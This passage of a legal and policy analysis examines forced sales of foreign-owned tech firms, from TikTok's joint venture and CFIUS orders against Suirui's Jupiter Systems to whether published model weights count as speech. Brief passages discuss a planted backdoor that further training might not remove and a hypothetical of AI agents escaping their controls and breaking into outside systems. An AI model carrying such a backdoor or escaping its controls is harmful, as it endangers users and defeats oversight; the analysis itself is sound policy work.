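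- **Licence.** The joint venture reviews and retrains the licensed algorithm only after ByteDance hands it over, Quartz (2026) reported.
- **Retraining.** The venture's launch announcement, published by Silver Lake, promised to keep the algorithm in Oracle's American cloud. By March the venture's general counsel was telling the White House that retraining was under way.

The public doesn't know whether ByteDance handed over one copy of the code or keeps supplying new versions. In May, Senator Edward Markey (2026) asked the joint venture about this, and also which models it would retrain and by when. He doubted that reviewing the code would work. TikTok's algorithms run to an estimated two billion lines, and a Justice Department official had told the D.C. Circuit that Oracle expected a review to take three years. Markey imagined ByteDance hiding a malicious change in an urgent security patch,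 which the venture would have to install quickly or leave users exposed while it checked the code. Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok saga* argues that Oracle can audit the algorithm but can't block updates from ByteDance's retained intellectual property.

The administration considers the separation real enough to allow TikTok on government phones. A 2022 law bars federal devices from carrying TikTok or successor apps "developed or provided by" ByteDance or a company it owns. *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, concludes that the new TikTok falls outside that law. It interprets "owned" as controlled and finds that ByteDance's 19.9 percent stake doesn't give it control. It also finds that ByteDance is no longer the developer, because the joint venture is revising the app's most critical component. Vought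 (2026) therefore lifted the device ban on August 10 in *Rescission of M-23-13*.

Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) objects that Congress banned TikTok by name and that ByteDance plainly still owns part of it. The lawyers' reading also has a thin factual basis. They relied on a letter from the venture's own general counsel for their account of its independence, and they conceded that different facts could call their reading into question.

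### The challenge in Tan v. Trump

Two software engineers in California, Zhaocheng Anthony Tan and Garrett Reid, asked the D.C. Circuit in March 2026 to declare the extensions and the sale unlawful and to order the Attorney General to investigate. Tan owns shares in Alphabet and Reid owns shares in Meta, and both companies have video services that compete with TikTok. A former ByteDance employee joined them under the name John Doe.

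Their case, No. 26-1047, rests mainly on the ban on any operational relationship. In *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend*, Ballou (2026) argues for the petitioners that the algorithm licence, ByteDance's control of advertising and e-commerce, and the board seat of Shou Chew, who runs TikTok's global business, all violate this ban. Citing Doe's account, they add in the petition that the two companies share engineers, office software and AI models, and that ByteDance staff in China help write searches of American user data and often receive the results. They also note that Apple's store gives the American app the same identification number as TikTok's app in countries such as Serbia and Pakistan.

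No court has tested these allegations, and a laid-off employee has reasons to judge the arrangement harshly. But the petition relies partly on TikTok's own statements. In 2024 TikTok told the same court that a new team would need years to learn the source code well enough to maintain it, and that in the meantime the team would need ByteDance software tools that the act barred it from using. If TikTok was not exaggerating, the joint venture still depends on ByteDance.

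The petition also alleges that the administration turned away a $20 billion bid from a group led by the businessman Frank McCourt, $6 billion more than the winning investors paid. McCourt's team had designed its bid to comply with the act. If the allegation is true, the government passed over a buyer willing to finance a cleaner separation.

The government has not responded to the merits of the case. In May, it moved to dismiss on timing and standing (the right to sue), according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*. The act gives challengers 90 days to file. The government counts from the September 25 order, which would make the petition 71 days late. The petitioners count from January 22, when the deal closed and Trump announced it, which would put them well within the limit.

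The order's wording partly supports each side. Trump determined in September that the sale "is" a qualified divestiture, but only "once its implementation agreements are executed". If the government is right, the time to challenge the deal ran out on December 24, about four weeks before it closed. Future buyers and sellers could also get approval for a framework, wait 90 days, and then settle the details.

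On standing, the government argues that shareholders can't sue over a fall in the value of Alphabet or Meta shares because the injury is to the companies, and that the injury is also speculative. It attributes Doe's lost job to decisions by others. The petitioners reply that they lost money, that Doe lost his job and that ByteDance is receiving Reid's data illegally. They add that courts have allowed shareholder suits of this kind.

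In July the court left the motion to dismiss for the panel that will hear the full case, which was still open in mid-November 2026. If the court sets aside Trump's finding, the ban would in principle apply to TikTok again, although the Attorney General would still have to enforce it. If the petitioners lose on standing, Congress could write a future statute that expressly lets rival bidders or competing companies challenge a sale, and that runs the time limit for challenges from the date the final terms become public. Even then, each challenger would need an injury that a court recognises.

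### Licensing and retraining a language model

If DeepSeek accepted the same terms as ByteDance, an American joint venture would run the chatbot, keep its records in an American cloud, and license and retrain the model. The first two steps would help because chats would no longer go to servers in China and DeepSeek could not replace the model without notice.

The comparison with TikTok does not hold for retraining. A recommendation system learns largely from what people watch, so American viewing records can supply much of what it needs. A language model gets most of its abilities from initial training on an enormous body of text, which American users' chats can't replace. "Retrain" could also mean giving DeepSeek's weights some further training. This is relatively cheap and might reduce visible political slant, but it starts from everything the model has already learned. Unless the joint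 venture knew the trigger for a planted backdoor, it could not be sure that further training had removed it.

The venture could instead train a new model from scratch. The new model would not be derived from the old weights, but the venture would need DeepSeek's training methods rather than a licence to its model, and it would have to pay for the computing. It would also have to check the training data, since a new model can learn the same hidden behaviour from the same documents.

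The venture would have to rely on testing, because engineers could not review weights the way they review code. An engineer can read a line of code and say what it does, however long all two billion lines might take, but nobody can do that with a single number among billions of weights.

Markey's question about updates matters even more for an AI developer. A one-time licence would leave the venture with a model that rivals would soon overtake, unless it could build the next one itself. A continuing licence would keep the product competitive, but DeepSeek would keep choosing the training data for each new version, and Beijing could cut off access to new versions. On an ordinary reading, PAFACA forbids that kind of operational relationship, though the President approved one for TikTok.

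The government lawyers' reasoning about TikTok would also apply poorly to an AI developer. If retraining the critical component means that ByteDance no longer develops the app, an American company that gives DeepSeek's weights a little further training could argue that DeepSeek no longer develops the resulting product. Homeland Security's order against DeepSeek, by contrast, covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's technology.

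The settlement would add little for models that DeepSeek has already published. Without a joint venture, an American cloud company can already download the weights, keep customers' chats in the United States and train the model further. The venture would be useful mainly for models that DeepSeek has not yet released, and it could get those only by continuing to deal with DeepSeek.

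## What the US Constitution allows

Even a statute written for AI developers could fail in court. The Supreme Court upheld PAFACA because TikTok collects data that China could demand. That reasoning applies much better to a chatbot hosted in China than to a model people run on their own machines. A law that named a US-owned developer would face further problems, though Congress could avoid most of them by writing general rules and letting judges apply them.

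### How PAFACA survived

Courts review most laws that burden speech under one of two standards. Strict scrutiny applies to laws aimed at what someone says, and the government must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Intermediate scrutiny applies to laws unrelated to content, which need only serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

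In December 2024 the D.C. Circuit assumed that strict scrutiny applied and upheld PAFACA anyway. It accepted two government interests, each compelling on its own: keeping Americans' data from China, and stopping China from secretly manipulating what Americans watch. It rejected the government's suggestion that foreign ownership left TikTok without speech rights. The First Amendment doesn't protect foreign organisations operating abroad, but TikTok Inc. is a California company operating in the United States.

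The court also thought a sale might threaten free speech less than supervision would. TikTok's 2022 offer would have let officials shut the app down in some circumstances, and the court warned that involving the government in a platform's daily operations would raise its own First Amendment questions. Supporters of forced sales could make the same argument against a testing system that lets officials withdraw a model after its release.

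The Supreme Court ruled on January 17, 2025, two weeks after the parties filed their last briefs. No justice dissented. The majority reasoned more narrowly than the D.C. Circuit had, assuming without deciding that the First Amendment applied. It noted that TikTok had found no earlier case treating a rule about corporate control as a direct regulation of speech. It then applied intermediate scrutiny, because PAFACA depended on who controlled TikTok and TikTok couldn't avoid the law by showing different videos.

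China's possible access to data on 170 million Americans was enough to justify the law. The majority didn't decide whether the fear of manipulation was also a valid reason, since it concluded that Congress would have passed the law because of the data concern alone. It stressed the "inherent narrowness" of its holding and said that a law targeting any other speaker would need a separate inquiry.

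Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but rejected the manipulation argument, writing that "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'" He distinguished speaking in concert with a foreign adversary from letting that adversary spy on Americans.

### A model that sends no data abroad

The data argument applies easily to DeepSeek's own chatbot, which stores conversations in China. The government would still need evidence about how many Americans use the chatbot and what they reveal. It spent years gathering similar evidence about TikTok, and both courts relied on it.

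The data argument fails for a hospital that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own machines, so the government would need another reason to act. It could cite the risk of manipulation, a reason the D.C. Circuit accepted and the Supreme Court left open. But the D.C. Circuit was worried about China's continuing power to change what Americans see, and DeepSeek can't change the hospital's copy. A sale wouldn't change that copy either, yet even under intermediate scrutiny the government must show that the law achieves its aim better than having no law would.

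The government might have a stronger case with a security argument. A backdoor that makes a model write unsafe code is dangerous regardless of the views in the model's output, so a court could treat a law against it as content-neutral. But this argument supports restricting the model files more than forcing a change of owner, since existing copies would still contain the backdoor.

A law against models that repeat Beijing's views would be the hardest for Congress to defend in court. TikTok could not avoid PAFACA by changing its content, and the Supreme Court took this as confirmation that PAFACA was content neutral. A developer could avoid a law against repeating Beijing's views by changing its model's answers about Taiwan, so that law would probably face strict scrutiny.

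DeepSeek might have no speech claim. The Supreme Court said in a footnote that the First Amendment didn't protect whatever ByteDance expressed abroad, and the same should be true of weights DeepSeek publishes from Hangzhou. Americans, such as the hospital or Hugging Face, are more likely challengers, since the Court has long recognised a right to receive information as well as to distribute it.

### Whether published weights are speech

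The main precedents come from disputes over encryption in the 1990s. The State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The Ninth Circuit held that his source code was speech because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other. The ruling expressly excluded object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled, so the ruling is not binding. Two other appeals courts have since held that the First Amendment covers source code, though one still upheld an order against distributing a program that unlocked DVDs.

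Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights are more like object code. Even a skilled engineer can't understand billions of numbers by reading them, and people share weights mainly so that computers can run the model. He borrows law professor Orin Kerr's point that handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that doesn't make the padlock speech. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also class sharing weights as conduct. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, doubt that the First Amendment protects weights, but think it probably protects a model's algorithms and the text people create with the model.

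The Abundance Institute told the Commerce Department in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024) that the First Amendment limits the government's power over both the publication and the use of open models. Preston Byrne, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, argues that the user is both speaker and listener, because a model answers only when someone asks. On this view, a rule about how people use a language model regulates expression, whether or not the model's weights count as speech.

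Rozenshtein accepts part of this. He writes that a limit on sharing weights may violate users' rights if it stops them from using the model, just as the government couldn't ban a video game merely because its object code isn't speech. He considers this exception minor because most people use models through the cloud. But it matters a great deal for downloaded Chinese models, since a hospital that wants to keep its records private, for example, needs the weights.

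Courts could therefore apply intermediate scrutiny to a ban on model weights even if they decided that weights aren't speech. The government would have a decent chance of defending the ban if it could prove a security danger and Americans could still get comparable models elsewhere. Its case would be weaker if the banned model had no good substitute.

The option to sell would also help the government in court. Some TikTok users called PAFACA a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before it happens, which courts view with great suspicion. The D.C. Circuit disagreed because TikTok's new owners could show the same videos. DeepSeek's new owners could likewise publish the same weights, unless the law also banned every model trained before the sale. The government could not use this argument to defend a plain ban on the files. Mark and Scher think a requirement for official approval before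 release could survive a constitutional challenge if it came with procedural safeguards.

Mowshowitz doubts that a sweeping free speech victory in court would leave powerful models unregulated. If courts stopped officials from controlling how people use these models, he expects the government to stop developers from training them or most people from getting them.

### Due process and the Ralls case

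The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking someone's property without due process of law. *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) applied this rule to a forced sale. Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought several companies with wind farm projects in Oregon, near restricted Navy airspace (National Law Review, 2014). President Obama prohibited the purchase after Ralls had completed it, and the sale cost Ralls about $6 million.

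Ralls had met officials and given them evidence, but the D.C. Circuit held that this was not enough because the company never learned what it needed to rebut. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), an owner must receive notice of the planned action, access to the evidence behind it, and a chance to answer that evidence. The government may withhold only classified material (Ropes & Gray, 2014).

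Suppose CFIUS objected to a Chinese company's purchase of an American AI laboratory because of published test results and an intelligence report about the buyer. CFIUS would have to disclose the test results but could keep the intelligence report secret. The buyer could argue that the testers had used an outdated model.

Ralls' rights depended partly on timing. The court reasoned that Ralls' property rights had fully vested when the purchase closed, according to Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Decision in Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS May Provide a Peek*. A company that asks CFIUS for clearance before buying would have a weaker claim, because it doesn't yet own what it plans to buy.

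A May 2026 ruling on Jupiter Systems shows how little disclosure may be enough. Its Chinese owner, Suirui, complained that CFIUS had supplied only a summary of its unclassified evidence. The judge rejected the government's argument that the trial court couldn't consider the complaint, but ruled against Suirui. According to the Congressional Research Service, the judge found that CFIUS's letters had disclosed its concerns and the evidence it relied on. Suirui had also had a chance to respond.

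Congress can provide less process when it acts by statute, because it doesn't have to hold a hearing or make findings before it passes a law. Schutzen notes TikTok's objection that Congress had judged the threat itself and left no role for a neutral decision-maker. The D.C. Circuit answered a related complaint by pointing out that TikTok had already held at least 14 meetings or calls with officials and given nine written presentations. If the President designated a developer under PAFACA's general rules, the only process might be a public notice and a report to Congress. The court didn't rule on that part of the law, because no President had used it.

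The government would very likely violate *Ralls* if it forced a sale the way Commerce restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, without showing the owner any unclassified evidence. Commerce sent Anthropic a private letter telling it to deny foreign nationals access to two of its models, and Anthropic withdrew them from everyone. The government had published neither the directive nor its reasons when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) criticised it. Commerce revoked the directive on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

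### Laws that name one company

The Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a named person or group without a trial. PAFACA names TikTok, so the D.C. Circuit had to decide whether it was a punishment. The court assumed that the ban on attainders protects companies and applied three tests:

- **History.** Does the law resemble traditional legislative punishments, such as confiscating property or barring someone from a profession? The court compared PAFACA to ordinary limits on a company's lines of business. TikTok could sell at any time and return to the market.
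- **Function.** Does the burden reasonably serve a purpose other than punishment? The court said that removing a risky owner was a normal response to a security risk.
- **Motive.** Did Congress mean to punish? TikTok needed unmistakable evidence, and a few hostile remarks by legislators didn't amount to that.

If Congress ordered the owners of OpenAI to sell because the company's AI agents had repeatedly escaped their controls, the order would still require a sale rather than a confiscation, which would help the government. The second test would be harder to pass. The ByteDance sale was meant to remove the danger posed by the company's ties to China. OpenAI's new owners might keep the same engineers and methods, and if the sale didn't make the company safer, it would look more like a punishment. A law banning a named chief executive from running any AI developer would be even riskier for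 Congress, because barring someone from an occupation is a traditional form of attainder.

OpenAI could also argue that Congress had singled it out unfairly. In *News America Publishing v. FCC* (1988), the D.C. Circuit struck down a law on joint ownership of newspapers and television stations because it targeted one owner, Rupert Murdoch, "with the precision of a laser beam". Murdoch differed from similar owners only by an accident of timing. The court later distinguished TikTok's case because the government had shown dangers specific to TikTok. A law aimed only at OpenAI would be harder to defend, because models from Anthropic, Google and Meta have also broken into outside systems.

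Congress could avoid most of these objections by passing a general law on persistent violators. The law would define the violations and the remedy, and a court would decide whether a particular developer qualified as one. The developer would therefore get a trial, which a bill of attainder denies.

### Whether the government would have to pay

The Fifth Amendment also requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use. A regulation automatically counts as a taking if it forces an owner to accept a physical invasion of their property or removes all economically beneficial use of it. TikTok relied on the second rule, arguing that PAFACA would destroy its American business.

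The D.C. Circuit disagreed because TikTok could still sell its other code, its user base and its brand without the recommendation algorithm. TikTok replied that a sale was impractical, largely because of China's export restrictions. The court said a foreign adversary could not make an American law unconstitutional by obstructing a sale. A Chinese AI developer would probably get the same answer if Beijing blocked the export of its weights.

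A US-owned developer would rarely meet the automatic test either. If a rushed sale cut the price by 10 percent, Anthropic's owners would still receive 90 percent. They could still ask a court to apply the Supreme Court's 1978 *Penn Central* decision, which weighs the size of the loss, the owners' reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. That test is flexible, but it is hard for owners to win under it. The founders' special voting share would be difficult to price.

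Senator Sanders' plan for public ownership raises a different problem. If the government took half of a company's shares, it would be acquiring property for itself rather than making the owners sell to someone else. It would probably have to pay for the shares unless it could justify the plan as a tax.

### Emergency powers

The last major limit comes from a statute rather than the Constitution, though it also protects access to ideas. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets a President declare an emergency over a foreign threat and restrict many kinds of transactions, but it exempts "informational materials". Congress widened that exemption in 1994 to cover information in any format.

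In August 2020, President Trump used IEEPA to prohibit transactions with ByteDance, and the Commerce Department listed the app store and hosting services that companies would have to stop providing. Federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania blocked these rules before they took effect, citing IEEPA's exemption for informational materials. They reasoned that the exemption covers the videos people share on TikTok, and that the President couldn't suppress them indirectly by cutting off the app's suppliers. A third judge, in California, relied on the First Amendment instead when blocking a similar order against the messaging app WeChat, which had no real substitute for many Chinese-speaking Americans.

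None of these rulings decided whether Trump could make ByteDance sell. He had ordered the sale separately under CFIUS's statute, which has no such exemption. ByteDance challenged that order too, but the court put the case on hold at the parties' request, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

The exemption could still obstruct an emergency ban on Chinese models. Users could argue that it covers weights because it covers compact discs, which also can't be read without a machine. The government could reply that a disc stores a finished work, while weights make a computer do new work. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it arguable that an AI model and its outputs are informational materials. The company Legion Legaltech made that argument in its June 2026 lawsuit over the Anthropic directive. Export control law has no equivalent exemption, but it governs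 what leaves the country rather than what Americans download from China.

The exemption might also affect narrower bans. Commerce's authority to ban Kaspersky's software also rests on IEEPA, so challengers could raise the same objection if Commerce used that authority against Chinese models. Congress could pass a law stating whether the exemption covers weights, although the First Amendment would still apply.

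### Foreign-controlled and US-owned developers

| Limit | Foreign-controlled developer | US-owned developer |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Data collection can justify a sale; the case is weaker for models run offline | Full speech rights; the government needs a reason based on conduct |
| Due process | Notice and unclassified evidence, if it owns property in the United States | The same, with less need for secret evidence |
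| Attainder and singling out | Congress can probably name it if the danger comes from its owner | Naming it is risky, especially if rivals behave similarly |
| Takings | A chance to sell probably defeats the claim | Usually the same, unless the government takes the shares itself |
| Emergency powers | IEEPA may apply, but perhaps not to weights | IEEPA offers little basis for a sale without a foreign interest |

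Courts would also defer less to the government in a case about a US-owned developer's safety record. In both TikTok rulings, judges gave weight to official predictions about China because they consider themselves poorly placed to assess foreign threats. They are more used to deciding whether an American company broke a rule.

A general safety law might avoid heightened First Amendment scrutiny. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close a bookshop that customers used for prostitution, without applying such scrutiny, because the public health law had nothing to do with books. A developer whose owners were forced to sell because it repeatedly left dangerous systems unsecured would be in a similar position, although it could argue that a law covering only AI developers singles out businesses that produce speech.

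The developer would have a much better case if it could show that officials wanted to punish it for its opinions. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech by designating it a supply-chain risk. If a President publicly quarreled with a developer and then sought its sale, the owners would have similar evidence of retaliation.

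## How ordered sales have been carried out

A government's win in court doesn't by itself make an owner sell. Most forced sales in the United States have involved purchases that CFIUS discovered late. In the best-known cases, none of the businesses that owners had to sell developed large AI models. In the table below, the time given for Grindr runs from the buyer's first stake to CFIUS's demand for a sale, because no President issued an order.

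| Buyer and business | Years from purchase to order | Deadline | Outcome | What the buyer could already reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ralls, Oregon wind farms (2012) | 0.5 | 90 days | Ralls sued, won on due process and settled in 2015 | Sites near restricted Navy airspace |
| Kunlun, Grindr (2019) | About 3 | June 2020, by agreement | Kunlun sold in June 2020 | Users' profiles, messages and HIV status |
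| Beijing Shiji, StayNTouch (2020) | 1.5 | 120 days | Shiji sold about six months after the order | Hotel guests' records |
| ByteDance, Musical.ly (2020) | 2.7 | 90 days | The deadline lapsed; ByteDance sold in 2026 under PAFACA | The app's technology and American users' data |
| MineOne, Wyoming bitcoin mine (2024) | 1.9 | 120 days | MineOne agreed to sell to an American company | Land within a mile of a nuclear missile base |
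| Suirui, Jupiter Systems (2025) | 5.4 | 120 days, extended to 210 | A court gave control to a receiver in May 2026 | Disputed, but possibly source code and customer data |
| HieFo, EMCORE's chip business (2026) | 1.7 | 180 days | Unclear; the deadline fell around July 1, 2026 | Chip designs, know-how and a factory |

### Owners who sold

Kunlun, a Chinese games company, bought most of the gay dating app Grindr in January 2016 and the rest two years later, without filing with CFIUS. In 2019 CFIUS told it to sell, and Kunlun agreed to do so by June 2020. It sold on time for about $608 million, having paid about $245 million, so a forced seller with a year to find a buyer doesn't always lose money. But Reuters had reported that Kunlun gave engineers in Beijing access to the personal information of millions of Americans, and selling the app couldn't recover any data they might have copied.

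Beijing Shiji, which sells technology to hotels, bought StayNTouch in 2018. StayNTouch's software handles bookings and guest check-in. In March 2020, President Trump ordered Shiji to sell StayNTouch and immediately barred Shiji from accessing guest data. By September, MCR, an American hotel company, owned the business.

MineOne, a bitcoin mining company with Chinese majority owners, agreed to sell its Wyoming sites to the American miner CleanSpark days before President Biden ordered it to divest its land near F.E. Warren Air Force Base in May 2024. The order also required MineOne to remove its equipment from the land. Officials can check whether equipment has been removed far more easily than they can check whether someone has deleted a file of model weights.

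ByteDance held out much longer. The August 2020 order gave it 90 days to sell. The government granted two short extensions, let the second expire in December and never asked a court to enforce the order. ByteDance gave up majority control of TikTok's American business almost five and a half years after the order, under a different law.

Even this list gives a poor picture of what usually happens, because presidential orders tend to come after negotiations have failed. Freshfields' *Jupiter Out of Orbit* (2026), by lawyers who advise companies on CFIUS reviews, describes voluntary sales as usually faster and out of public view. In 2024 CFIUS looked at 98 deals that nobody had reported to it and requested filings for 12, according to The Wire China. It requested nine more in 2025. Jupiter and HieFo are the only unreported purchases that led to a presidential order between January 2025 and August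 2026. The other companies may have won clearance, accepted conditions or sold, and outsiders usually can't tell which.

Therefore, most owners who have to sell probably do so quietly. But nobody outside the government can count those sales, or check how long the owners took or what they kept.

### The Jupiter case

Suirui's purchase of Jupiter Systems led to the first lawsuit the US government has brought to enforce a sale order. Jupiter has about 30 employees and makes the processors that run large video walls in command centres. Every branch of the US military has bought its products. Suirui, a Beijing company that sells video conferencing, bought Jupiter on February 28, 2020 for $7.5 million. A person familiar with the deal told The Wire China that Suirui thought the purchase was too small to report and the cost of dealing with CFIUS was too high.

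CFIUS first tried to contact Jupiter on March 27, 2024, but its emails bounced because they were addressed to a chief executive who had left. Over the following months it sent more than a dozen sets of questions and learned that China Mobile, a state-owned company that the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company, held 8.9 percent of Suirui.

That December, CFIUS offered to let Suirui keep Jupiter if Suirui became a passive owner with limited access to Jupiter's products and data. Jupiter would also have needed to have American citizens as its top executives, undergo outside cybersecurity audits and publicly disclose its foreign ownership. Suirui and Jupiter rejected the terms and, according to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Suirui Group Co., Ltd* (2026), stopped engaging with CFIUS. Officials opened a formal review in April 2025 and proposed terms for giving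 up the purchase voluntarily, which the companies also refused.

Trump's order of July 8, 2025 gave Suirui 120 days to sell Jupiter Systems (*Regarding the Acquisition of Jupiter Systems, LLC by Suirui International Co., Limited*, Federal Register, 2025). The order also immediately barred Suirui's staff from Jupiter's non-public source code, technical information, computer systems and American premises. The companies had a week to set up controls and had to certify their compliance every week. CFIUS could reject any buyer within 30 days.

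Jupiter began putting controls in place the following week. It cut off two people who worked for both companies, including Jay Xia, Jupiter's chief executive. But Xia stayed in his job and sent the government the weekly updates on the search for a buyer.

In that search, Jupiter talked to at least three companies from the United Arab Emirates without success. According to court filings, Suirui rejected an offer of less than $10.5 million from NanoLumens, an American display maker, though NanoLumens' chief executive remembers only "limited exploratory discussions". Jupiter's operations director, Matt Pestana, testified that Suirui didn't expect Beijing to approve a sale to an American company.

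CFIUS extended the deadline by 60 days and then again to February 3, 2026. It said it would consider another extension only if Suirui produced full terms for a sale by January 20. Suirui missed both dates. The Justice Department sued on February 9 and soon afterwards asked the court to appoint a receiver to run Jupiter while the case continued.

### Why the court took control away

Suirui said it was willing to sell on reasonable terms, but Judge Amir Ali appointed a receiver on May 26. Both sides agreed that Suirui had not sold and that courts can't review the President's findings. After Ali rejected the companies' due process complaint, the main dispute was whether the government had shown that it would suffer irreparable harm if Suirui stayed in charge during the case.

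Ali required evidence of harm beyond the government's assertion, and he found it in two risks that came with Suirui's control of Jupiter. Chinese law could oblige Suirui to share information with the state, and someone could introduce weaknesses into Jupiter's hardware or software to get at the data on its customers' systems. Freshfields stresses that the government didn't have to prove that Suirui had done either.

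The companies argued that the purchase had closed years earlier and that the government's slowness showed there was no emergency. Ali disagreed because officials had pursued an orderly sale and sued promptly after the last deadline. He also considered monitoring, reporting and extra time, but these would have left Suirui in control. He accepted that a receiver might disrupt the business, but held Suirui partly responsible because it had already had "extensive opportunities to divest", as the Congressional Research Service quotes him.

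The military's purchases are the best evidence against the government's claim of urgency. Pestana told the court that part of the Defense Department bought Jupiter processors for a military installation in December 2025 and again in March 2026, when the order was already in force. Perhaps the purchasers trusted the temporary controls, in which case the controls were working better than the government's lawyers suggested.

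The court-appointed receiver, a restructuring specialist named Bradley Sharp, quickly took control of Jupiter. After his appointment, he wrote to the two dual employees that they had "no authority" over the company and that he had suspended them. Suirui remains the owner until the court decides whether to compel a sale.

By May 29, Suirui and Jupiter Systems had appealed the injunction and the receiver order (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Suirui And Jupiter Systems Appeal Injunction, Receiver Order*). On June 3, Judge Ali refused to suspend the receivership during the appeal. The D.C. Circuit is considering only whether he was right to appoint a receiver at this stage.

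Jupiter may not survive long enough to benefit from a ruling. Jupiter Systems (2026) told customers on May 29 that it was "operating as usual", but Sharp reported on June 17 that Jupiter would run out of cash by mid-July. On August 9, The Wire China's *Jupiter's Descent* (2026) described the company as close to bankruptcy and the dispute as ongoing.

Jupiter's financial trouble began before the receivership. Xia told officials at one point that the company could pay its bills for only two more weeks. Trump's order was meant to make Jupiter safe for its military customers, but at first it drove one away. Pestana wrote in October 2025 that the Air Force had stopped buying because of it. Suirui also complained that the request for a receiver was hindering a sale.

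An AI developer in receivership could collapse quickly, because it would have to keep paying for computing and its researchers could easily find other jobs. A court that wanted to preserve the business for a buyer might need to arrange funding on the day it appointed the receiver.

### How long Suirui kept control

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Before CFIUS contacted Jupiter | February 28, 2020 to March 27, 2024 | 1,489 |
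| Questions, negotiation and review | March 27, 2024 to July 8, 2025 | 468 |
| The order's deadline and its extensions | July 8, 2025 to February 3, 2026 | 210 |
| Missed deadline to receivership | February 3 to May 26, 2026 | 112 |
| Total | | 2,279 |

Suirui controlled Jupiter for about six years and three months. It bought the company before OpenAI released GPT-3, the language model that came out two years before ChatGPT.

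Almost two-thirds of that time passed before CFIUS made contact. Officials would probably notice the purchase of a leading AI laboratory much sooner, so the 790 days (about 26 months) from first contact to receivership are a better guide. The last two stages, after the President had ordered the sale, took 322 days, or about ten and a half months.

AI models become outdated in much less time than Suirui held on after it was ordered to sell. Moonshot went from Kimi K2 Thinking to Kimi K3 in less than 300 days, and within about five months Zhipu's open-weight model was about as good as Mythos Preview at building cyberattacks. Both are rough measures of how quickly models become outdated.

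If a Chinese company owned an American AI laboratory and resisted an order to sell it for as long as Suirui did, anyone might be able to download a model as good as the one that had alarmed the government before a receiver took over. The owner would also have controlled the training of the next model during those months.

Later cases should move faster than the first. The lawyer Loyaan Egal says in Morgan Lewis' *Jupiter's Descent, The Wire China* (2026), "When anything is the first, it's usually not going to be the quickest." But the government gave Suirui 210 of the 322 days, and only the other 112 came after the final deadline. If CFIUS had refused both extensions and the court had taken just as long, Suirui would have lost control after 232 days. With the 90-day deadline that Ralls and ByteDance received instead, it would have taken 202 days, still more than six months.

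An owner richer than Suirui might keep a company for longer after being ordered to sell it. Suirui was in financial trouble at home, where former employees were claiming unpaid wages and courts had frozen about $57 million of shares belonging to its founder and his wife. The owner of a major AI developer could pay for years of litigation and offer a President something in return for more time. ByteDance kept TikTok for years after its first deadline.

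For an AI laboratory, the immediate bar on the owner's access matters more than the date of the sale because, if the bar works, the owner stops learning about new models within days, however long the search for a buyer takes. In Jupiter's case, the bar depended heavily on weekly certificates from the companies themselves, although officials also held weekly meetings and visited the California site. A government that distrusted the owner would want its own people watching the laboratory's systems from the first day, or a receiver appointed much earlier.

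### What the buyers could keep

People who worked at Jupiter disagree about how much Suirui learned there. Sidney Rittenberg Jr., whom Suirui had put in charge of the company, told The Wire China that he refused to give Suirui's founder software code and sales data. Rittenberg resigned in late 2023 after the founder demoted him, and Xia took over. Justin Shong, the head of sales until 2024, says Suirui then got "access to our entire system", including code.

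Pestana contradicted this in court, saying that Suirui had monitored Jupiter's finances but never sought its technical data. Neither man is neutral, since Shong calls himself loyal to Rittenberg and Pestana was a senior manager at a company fighting the government's lawsuit. When lawyers asked a CFIUS official whether anyone had breached systems through Jupiter's products, she said she couldn't answer without revealing classified information.

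Some knowledge moved to China openly. Suirui revived a dormant Jupiter subsidiary in Shenzhen, which grew from no staff in 2020 to 33 in 2023 and filed for 11 Chinese patents on displays and video processing. The companies told CFIUS that most of these employees developed hardware and had no access to Jupiter's software code. Trump's order generally lets Suirui keep whatever the Asian subsidiaries acquired or created after the purchase, once CFIUS has verified it. Even after a sale, Suirui would therefore still have a team that had spent years developing Jupiter products.

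For the original technology, the order requires Suirui to certify that it has destroyed or handed over every copy of the source code it must give up. CFIUS can order an audit to check this. Auditors can search the machines they know about, but they can't prove that no employee has a copy at home.

The HieFo order shows a different difficulty, because the people who had to give up the technology also ran the business. In April 2024 HieFo, a company controlled by a Chinese citizen, bought EMCORE's indium phosphide chip design and manufacturing business. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb reports that the Treasury was concerned that HieFo would gain EMCORE's intellectual property, know-how and expertise, and that it might divert the chips from the United States.

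A sale can address the second worry, since the new owner decides where future chips go, but it does much less about the first. The White House's *Regarding the Acquisition of Certain Assets of EMCORE Corporation by HieFo Corporation* barred HieFo from giving outsiders access to the technology but let its own staff keep using it until the sale, since the factory would otherwise have had to stop. Like Suirui, HieFo must then destroy or transfer its copies of the intellectual property.

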